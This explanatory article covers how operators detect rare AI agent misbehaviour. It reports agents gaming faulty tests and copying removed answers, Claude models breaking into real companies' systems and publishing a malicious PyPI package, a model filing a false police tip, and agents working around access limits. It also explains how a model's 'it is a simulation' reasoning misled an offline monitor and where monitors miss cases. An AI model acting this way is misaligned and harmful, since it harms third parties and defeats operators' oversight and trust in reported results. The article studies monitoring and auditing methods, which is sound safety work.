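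Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. The experiment required one agent in each network to cheat in every round, while 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

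The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the 94% result, because most of the cheating neighbours were not chosen at random. Agents were also somewhat more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail, so a group stuck on the same problem might start cheating for that reason. But the experiments that changed only what an agent saw leave little doubt that one agent's cheating can cause another agent to cheat.

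It is less clear how far this applies outside the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and copying a few lines of forbidden code is much less serious than attacking another company. In most experiments, Vaid supplied the first cheat. In the networks, cheating disappeared when the agents moved to a second problem. The results also varied widely by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

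The most worrying result for an operator is that a dashboard chart of passed tests would have shown the spread of cheating as an improvement, because honest solutions always failed the faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs, and other agents came across them in the shared library where the platform saved every accepted proof. Soon all 34 of the group's remaining problems counted as solved.

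Testing agents one at a time would also have been misleading, since a model that cheated in 7% of cases when tested alone did so in 94% after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends testing models with other agents' graded work in view, and marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings work better before the system has accepted a cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but 12 did so after one warning and two after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored a warning.

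## Searching past transcripts at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past tests for similar incidents. By the next day, it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

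### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the runs that went wrong, Claude was doing hacking exercises run with an outside company, Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

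Six runs led to break-ins:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
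- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

A summary of test results would probably have shown nothing unusual. Six runs are 0.004% of the total, and the Mythos 5 run ended when its session timed out, as an ordinary failed attempt might.

The cases were easy to find once somebody looked for them. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs, could have exposed the problem sooner.

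### The case outside the first search

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of 9 September, this search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents.

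The missing set contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The agent tried to abandon the exercise when it could not reach its target, and tried to abandon it seven more times later in the run. The break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. It seems to have been outside the 141,006 runs. If so, even a perfect reading of those runs would have missed it.

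Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from agents that other agents had started. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

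Staff could not have read even the 9.2 million transcripts themselves, especially since the runs that mattered each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work.

A two-stage search finds a case only if both stages catch it. If the first stage forwards 90% of real cases and the second recognises 80% of those, the search finds 72% of real cases (0.9 × 0.8). The first stage also limits what kinds of misbehaviour the search can find. An agent that sabotaged an internal system without contacting any public address could have caused serious harm without its transcript reaching the second stage.

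The four cases also exclude an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

A search that finds no new cases is reassuring only if it would have found them had they existed. The four known cases provide a rough test. If the search catches each case independently with probability *r*, it will find all four with probability *r*⁴. This probability is 5% when

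*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

Finding four out of four therefore gives a 95% lower bound on recall of only about 47%. A search that misses slightly more than half of all cases would still find all four one time in 20. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise, so a search that caught one would probably catch the other three.

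Even 47% is too high, because Anthropic already knew about the four cases and its staff could have adjusted the wider search until it found them. AI agents had also found three of the four before, so unknown cases may be harder for an AI search to find.

If recall really was 47% and *k* further cases existed, the search would miss all of them with probability 0.53^*k*, which is 15% for three cases, 8% for four and 4% for five. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against five or more unknown break-ins of the same kind, but the search could easily have missed one or two.

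The clean result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. If a kind of misbehaviour leaves no sign that either stage looks for, recall for it is zero, and a hundred cases would produce the same clean result as none.

### Planted test cases

A better way to measure recall is to hide known examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. It could work like this:

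1. People outside the monitoring team prepare transcripts that contain several kinds of misbehaviour.
2. They mix these into the raw data before the first stage and keep a private list.
3. The monitoring team runs the search as usual, without knowing which transcripts are planted.
4. Afterwards, somebody compares the results with the list and removes the planted transcripts, so that they do not end up in incident counts or training data.

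The table shows how much an operator learns if the search finds every planted case.

| Planted cases, all found | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A search that misses some of them still lets the operator estimate recall and correct its count of real cases. If the search finds 90 out of 100, the estimated recall is 90%, with a lower bound of about 84%. Finding 18 real cases would then suggest a true total of about 20.

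The planted cases have to go through the whole system, because one component can perform very well while another stage loses the cases that component would have caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a test in which staff tried to get bad behaviour past the monitoring of training runs. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the test had covered one key component and not the full system.

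Planted cases must also be realistic. Anthropic could use transcripts from its simulated version of the hacking exercises, which it ran 150 times with Mythos 5. The model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. But in every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. A monitor might notice the same signs that the situation is fake and judge these transcripts differently from real ones. People planting cases could reduce this problem by copying real transcripts and changing the names, addresses and methods.

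Test writers can include only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. They should at least report recall separately for each kind. If the planted cases are split equally among five kinds, a search that catches every case of four kinds and none of the fifth still has an overall recall of 80%.

### A monitor misled by the agent's reasoning

In a small test of this sort, Anthropic ran its monitors on the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, mainly for sabotage. Another was the automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which can block an action before it happens.

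| Incident | Offline monitor | Claude Code check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Research model | Flagged the incident, but only from what the model wrote about the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the three. Flagging one per cent of that run's 1,881 actions would still produce about 19 flags, but a few scattered flags may not stand out in a long hacking exercise.

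Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

In Google's accidental training run, the danger was that a model would leave a shortcut out of its reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote openly about its attack but gave a false excuse for it. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always work, because the monitor caught the research model only through its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.

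The investigators had also relied too much on what Claude wrote. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim and wrote that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its reasoning alone.

Experiments had made the original explanation less convincing. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the agent had clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions.

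Anthropic also edited the transcript to add signs that the internet was real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that the target might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of attempts. The transcript was good evidence of what the agent had done, but Anthropic needed experiments to work out why.

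### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen somebody in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports.

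According to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

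A dashboard might well have counted this run as a success, because the model did the task it was asked to do on the page. The police website held an independent record, but the police had no reason to suspect an AI agent, and Anthropic had no routine access to police records.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a report on this and similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

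- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching webpages.

Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

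The October cases are consistent with the September result of the 481-million-transcript search, which covered only incidents at least as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe and found that they had minimal impact. But they show that Claude had done other things wrong on the internet that the September result did not cover.

### OpenAI's log review

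OpenAI also spent months reviewing its past records, Reuters reported in September 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control, but the two counts may be consistent, since one report can cover several events.

The number of incidents found in a log review is hard to interpret without knowing the search's coverage (the share of transcripts searched) and recall (the share of incidents in those transcripts that it caught). If a company searches a random half of its transcripts and catches half of the incidents in them, it finds about a quarter of all incidents, so six discoveries would suggest about 24 in total. A company that searches more thoroughly will tend to report more incidents even if its agents behave no worse, so comparing companies by the number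 they disclose would penalise thorough searching.

### When 0.01% is a large number

Routine monitoring usually produces rates instead of individual incidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated offline monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% each.

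A completion is usually one response from the model, and an agent may produce many in a single task. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents do 500,000 tasks a day. If each task takes 100 responses, the fleet produces 50 million responses a day. A rate of 0.01% would then mean 5,000 cases of getting around restrictions every day, and 0.0002% would mean 100 cases of clear dishonesty.

The figures are published as upper limits, so the real counts could be lower. The counts could also be higher, because the figures include only what the monitor detected.

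Counting responses instead of tasks also makes the rate look smaller. If 0.01% of responses get around a restriction and the cases are independent, about 1% of tasks with 100 responses will contain at least one such response. A manager would probably react very differently to these two figures, even though they describe the same behaviour.

A low overall rate can also hide tasks where misbehaviour is much more common. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic searched that model's training data for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model had excused because it was in a simulation. These occurred in about 0.025% of training episodes and were concentrated in tasks where the model used simulated websites and applications. In one group of such tasks, the rate early in training was about 0.65%, or 26 times the overall rate.

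In those tasks the model was right that the websites were simulated, and the rate fell to about 0.14% late in training. It is therefore unclear how much this behaviour contributed to the later attack. But Mythos 5 used the same excuse while attacking real systems. Anthropic had not been tracking this sort of biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents.

### METR's review of the risk report

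Anthropic's April risk update put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It focused on the chance that the model's own actions would contribute to later serious harm. Part of the argument was that earlier models had shown no warning signs of consistently pursuing harmful goals.

This is another null result, so its strength as evidence depends on how likely Anthropic was to see such signs. When Anthropic published the update, nobody at the company knew about the January break-in, which had happened about three months earlier. The agent in that incident was trying to complete its assigned exercise, so the break-in was not evidence of a hidden goal. But it shows that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed for months, even when the agent made no attempt to hide it.

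Anthropic admitted in the same document that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors created significant risks with Mythos Preview, but thought it would need to be more rigorous with more capable future models.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

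METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed because of the model's limited capabilities, an argument that does not require good monitoring. If a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low even if the monitors would miss an attempt. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on the monitoring that METR doubted.

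## Choosing which agent transcripts to read

Anthropic and OpenAI used AI models to search their old transcripts because there were too many for people to read. People can still read some, and what they learn depends heavily on which ones they choose. In the example fleet, five of 10,000 agents produce 50 bad tasks a day out of 500,000, and a dashboard may count all 50 as successes. A reviewer who picked transcripts at random could read for months without seeing a bad task.

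### Random samples and the rule of three

If a share *p* of tasks is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts include at least one bad task is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In the example fleet, *p* is 0.0001.

| Random transcripts read | Chance of including a bad task |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At five minutes per transcript, reading 30,000 would take more than 300 people a full working day.

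Much smaller samples are enough when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well staff understand research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of cases would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

Reading transcripts over more days also helps. An operator that reads 1,000 random transcripts a day will have read 30,000 after 30 days. But if the five agents keep misbehaving at the same rate, they will have done 1,500 bad tasks by then.

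If *n* random transcripts contain no bad tasks, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the share of bad tasks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand clean transcripts therefore put the limit at 0.3%. In this fleet, that would still allow 1,500 bad tasks a day, 30 times as many as in the example.

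### Reviewers who miss bad tasks

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad task they read. If they recognise only a share *r*, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises to 3/(*rn*). The operator then needs 37,500 transcripts instead of 30,000 if *r* is 80%, and 60,000 if *r* is 50%.

Vets make the same correction when they test for disease. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a Swedish survey designed to detect the bacterium if it had infected 1% of the country's sheep herds. With a perfect test, the researchers would have needed about 300 herds. They expected to recognise 95% of infected herds, so they needed 315.

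An automated reviewer can miss most of the defects that humans find. Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in *Catching One in Five* (2026). In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass/fail gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the gate's recall for defects like these is probably below 13% (3 ÷ 23).

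The AI judge attached to the same system detected much more than the gate reported. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

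Many of the missed defects were visible only across several messages. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who reads only the agent's last reply cannot tell whether the order contains dairy.

Suspected defects also need checking. In a later batch, a second round of review confirmed only 85 of 147.

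### Whole agents or scattered tasks

Choosing agents at random and reading everything they did is a poor way to find the bad tasks in the example, even though all of those tasks belong to five agents. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the operator would have to choose about 4,500 of the 10,000 agents. Reading all their tasks would mean reading 225,000 transcripts, 7.5 times as many as the operator would need to read in a random sample of transcripts.

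The next table divides the same 30,000 transcripts in different ways.

| How the operator chooses 30,000 transcripts | Chance of including a bad task |
|---|---|
| 3 from each of 10,000 agents | 97% |
| 10 from each of 3,000 agents | 80% |
| 50 from each of 600 agents | 27% |

After a few transcripts from an honest agent, further ones from the same agent add little. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the same problem for animals that live in herds. Sampling in groups, or cluster sampling, increases the sample needed to estimate a rate by a factor called the design effect:

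*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *b* is the number of transcripts read per agent, and *ρ* measures how alike one agent's tasks are, from 0 (no more alike than tasks from different agents) to 1 (identical). In the example, *ρ* is about 0.18. With 50 transcripts per agent, *D* is about 10, so the operator learns roughly as much about the fleet's rate from those 50 as from five transcripts chosen at random.

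Vets often accept this loss because travelling to a farm is expensive and testing another animal there is cheap. Reviewers may save time in a similar way if they need to learn an agent's instructions before they can judge its work. Some misbehaviour is also visible only across several tasks, for example when an agent leaves itself notes on how to get around a restriction.

Clustering makes bad tasks easier to find once a reviewer has found the first one. In the example, a reviewer who finds one bad task should read that agent's other 49 transcripts, because nine of them will also be bad.

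### Reading more where the risk is higher

An operator that knows which tasks are risky can read far fewer transcripts than one that samples the whole fleet at random. Suppose a fleet runs 500,000 tasks, 50 of them bad, and one type of task makes up 2% of the work but 80% of the bad tasks. That type then has 40 bad tasks among 10,000, or 0.4%. A random sample of about 750 transcripts of that type has a 95% chance of including a bad one, while a sample from the whole fleet would need about 30,000.

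Stratified sampling means dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately. The Swedish study also used it. About a fifth of the herds had more than 30 sheep, but they made up half of the sample because getting rid of *Salmonella* costs much more in a large herd.

Reading fewer transcripts this way works only if the operator is right about which type of task is risky. If that type contains only its proportional share of bad tasks, 750 transcripts have a 7% chance of including one. Even if the operator is right, a sample from one type gives almost no information about the others. In the example, the remaining ten bad tasks are spread among 490,000, and the operator would need to read about 147,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one.

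For tests of AI agents, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest several places to look. The authors include staff from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR. Their suggestions include:

- successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut
- runs that came close to a limit on their length
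- results just above or below the pass mark
- cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones

The Hugging Face break-in suggests adding tasks that no model has solved honestly.

An operator that reads more of the risky tasks has to correct for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose reviewers find three bad tasks among 750 of the risky type and none among 250 others. Dividing three by 1,000 gives 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate. The operator should weight each result by that group's share of the fleet's work:

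0.02 × (3 ÷ 750) + 0.98 × (0 ÷ 250) = 0.00008, or 0.008%.

This is close to the true rate of 0.01%, although an estimate based on three cases is very uncertain.

### Why most alerts are false

Another option is to have a monitor read every transcript and have people check its alerts. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It will raise 40 true alerts a day and about 500 false ones, so only 7% of its alerts will be true.

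Reading the alerts is still far better than reading transcripts at random, because one alert in 13.5 points to a bad task, compared with one random transcript in 10,000. But checking 540 alerts a day takes 45 hours, enough work for nearly six full-time reviewers, and most of the transcripts they read will be harmless. If they start dismissing alerts quickly, they may also dismiss some of the 40 true ones.

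Reviewers can avoid most false alerts by combining the monitor with knowledge of which task type is risky. If the monitor is equally accurate on every type, the risky type produces 32 true alerts and about ten false ones, while the rest of the fleet produces eight true alerts and about 490 false ones. A team with little time should therefore start with the about 42 alerts from the risky type.

Operators may also want to use the number of alerts to estimate the number of bad tasks. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. The flagged tasks consist of bad tasks that the monitor caught and good tasks that it flagged by mistake. Rearranging that relationship gives

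true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

Estimating how common a problem is from a detector's flags works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for agents, and its detector flagged 26.1% of them. After correcting for the detector's 82.5% recall and 5.8% false-positive rate, the figure was 26.5%.

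When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. Throughout the next table, the fleet has 50 bad tasks and the operator assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Actual false-positive rate | Alerts a day | Operator's estimate of bad tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 490 | −13 |
| 0.10% | 540 | 50 |
| 0.11% | 590 | 113 |

People would have to check about 380,000 good transcripts to measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. For a gate like the coffee brand's, which flagged nothing, the correction gives zero divided by zero.

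A more reliable method is to count only the alerts that reviewers confirm and divide that count by the monitor's recall. Here, that gives 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50 bad tasks. The false-positive rate then affects the reviewers' workload but not the estimate.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has produced far fewer alerts than this example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or about seven a day, from tens of millions of runs, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, though employees probably report the more obvious cases.

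Reading everything with a capable AI model is also expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a two-stage audit in which simple rules choose the actions that an AI auditor examines. The test used 149 recorded runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| Result | Auditor examines every action | Auditor examines selected actions |
|---|---|---|
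| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Average tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The two-stage audit used 69% fewer tokens but missed somewhat more unsafe runs. In 14 of its 59 detections, safety guardrails blocked the auditor from processing the transcript, and the researchers counted the refusal as a detection.

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so false alerts were a minor problem in the test. In the example fleet, a false-positive rate of 5.9% would produce more than 29,000 false alerts a day and about 36 true ones. That rate is imprecise because it is based on 68 safe runs, and it might be lower on routine work, but it would have to be far lower before people could check every alert.

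### Comparing groups of agents

Monitors and risk categories work best for misbehaviour that someone has already thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps people find other kinds. The tool compares groups of agents and directs a reviewer to whatever one group does unusually often.

The tool works in five steps:

1. It splits each transcript into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
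2. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out details such as file names. Two agents that search different programs for a function should get almost the same summary.
3. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions have similar numbers. The tool then places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
4. For each group, it calculates how densely the group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
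5. A reviewer opens actions from the areas with the largest differences. The tool can also suggest an order that favours large differences and avoids showing many near-identical actions.

Suppose reading files makes up 30% of every group's actions, while looking through old versions of the code makes up 17% of one group's actions and 1% of the other groups'. Reading files is more common, but its rate is the same in every group. The rate of looking through old versions differs by 16 percentage points, so that behaviour would stand out on the map.

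The researchers found something similar in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. The original code was still in each project's version history. The tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 searched that history, found the code and copied it. After the researchers reported the problem, the test's maintainers removed the history and reran the models.

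| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of about 6.25%, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, four of the five models solved only two fewer tasks each once they could no longer copy the answers, which could partly be chance. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, which solved about five fewer and took nearly four times as long.

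An AI judge might have missed this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another test, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they described the exploit.

Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to open before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Test | Share of actions that were misbehaviour | Actions opened with Hodoscope | Actions opened at random |
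|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

This is a six- to 23-fold reduction. In each case, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and looked at at most 12 actions. But the measurements assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group and recognises misbehaviour on sight.

The misbehaviour in these tests was also far more common than in the example fleet. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour that occurs in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Even if a 23-fold reduction carried over to a fleet where 0.01% of tasks are bad, reviewers would still need to read about 1,300 transcripts instead of 30,000.

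A more basic weakness is that the method detects only behaviour that differs between groups. If every group rewrites tests in 10% of its actions, the difference is zero, although the misbehaviour is very common. This is a serious problem for fleets made up of copies of one model, because comparing the copies would reveal little about behaviour they all share. The operator could instead compare the model with an older version, or compare its behaviour on tasks with and without an opportunity to cheat. ImpossibleBench allows the second comparison because it changes ordinary programming tasks so that agents can pass only by cheating.

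Cost limits how much of a fleet the tool can cover. Analysing 11,855 actions cost about $35. If each of the fleet's 500,000 daily tasks takes 100 actions, analysing them all would cost about $150,000 a day at that rate. The operator could instead analyse a sample of 10,000 tasks for about $3,000. Cheaper models also worked about as well in the experiments.

Once reviewers have found a new kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to an automated monitor. This helped two weaker monitors in the study but made a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. It caught 86% of cheating before it received six examples and 58% afterwards, with 5% of honest runs wrongly flagged in both cases. The examples may have made it focus too narrowly on similar cases. Operators should remeasure a monitor's recall after changing its instructions.

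### What variation between runs can show

An average can hide large differences between tasks, as it did with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks. Differences between runs may also help an operator decide which transcripts to read.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether variation could help sort a monitor's findings. They ran an AI system 220 times on financial documents from 120 fictional companies. One hundred of the runs contained a deliberate error, such as a total that did not match the invoice. The system also had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and it gave its cross-checking stage no other documents to compare.

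Some monitors compared documents within a run, some compared each run with the others, and one checked whether the system as a whole had processed every expected document. The researchers measured variation in the number of findings per run by dividing its standard deviation by its average.

| What the monitors examined | Findings | Average per run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within a run | 10,136 | 46 | 0.02* |
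| Differences across runs | 97 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| The whole system | 220 | 1 | 0 |

*For the main monitor, which produced 99% of these findings.

Almost no variation between runs suggests a fault that affects every run in the same way. The invoice fault produced about 46 findings per run whether or not the documents contained an error. High variation is a better reason to read individual runs, because it suggests a problem that occurs only under some conditions.

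Fixed rules then sent the less severe findings, more than 97% of the total, to automatic tracking and the other 243 to people. Of those 243, 220 arose because the simulation mistakenly counted hidden files as missing documents, and only 23 concerned anything else. The split may therefore be a poor guide to how much work the rules save.

The monitors also failed to detect the deliberate errors. The findings looked the same for runs with errors and clean runs, although the researchers had expected variation to distinguish them. They suggest, plausibly, that a system that reads every document with the wrong template produces so many faults that one more error makes no visible difference. They recommend fixing such faults first and expect monitoring to find individual errors more reliably afterwards, but they have not tested this.

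The share of findings that people do not have to read is a poor measure of a monitoring system, because it doesn't count the problems that produced no finding. A small random audit would have done better here. Nearly half the runs contained a deliberate error, so a random sample of five would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such run. Somebody would still have had to compare the figures with the original documents to spot the error.

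### Reviewers' attention and customers' privacy

People get worse at finding things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Bad tasks in the example fleet are 100 times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, so someone who reads 96 random transcripts a day would see one about every five months of work.

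Planted cases can help keep reviewers alert, as well as measuring their recall. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. They missed fewer of the rare targets when the researchers included extra displays that always contained a target and told them the answer afterwards. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planting transcripts in which agents rewrite tests may therefore do little to help reviewers notice an agent that leaks data.

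The evidence is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. All these experiments involved looking at images, so planted cases could affect people who read transcripts differently.

Having two people read each transcript is a poor use of time when the aim is to find something rare. If two reviewers each independently catch 80% of the bad tasks in the same transcripts, together they catch 96%. If they read different transcripts instead, they cover twice as many and find, on average, 1.67 times as many bad tasks. A second reader is more useful for deciding whether a suspicious case is really misbehaviour.

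Reviewers can also save time by reading only part of a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the start and end of some transcripts, or a few messages on either side of a suspicious moment. They also recommend reading some in full, which matters because an agent can break a rule halfway through a long run and finish with an ordinary report.

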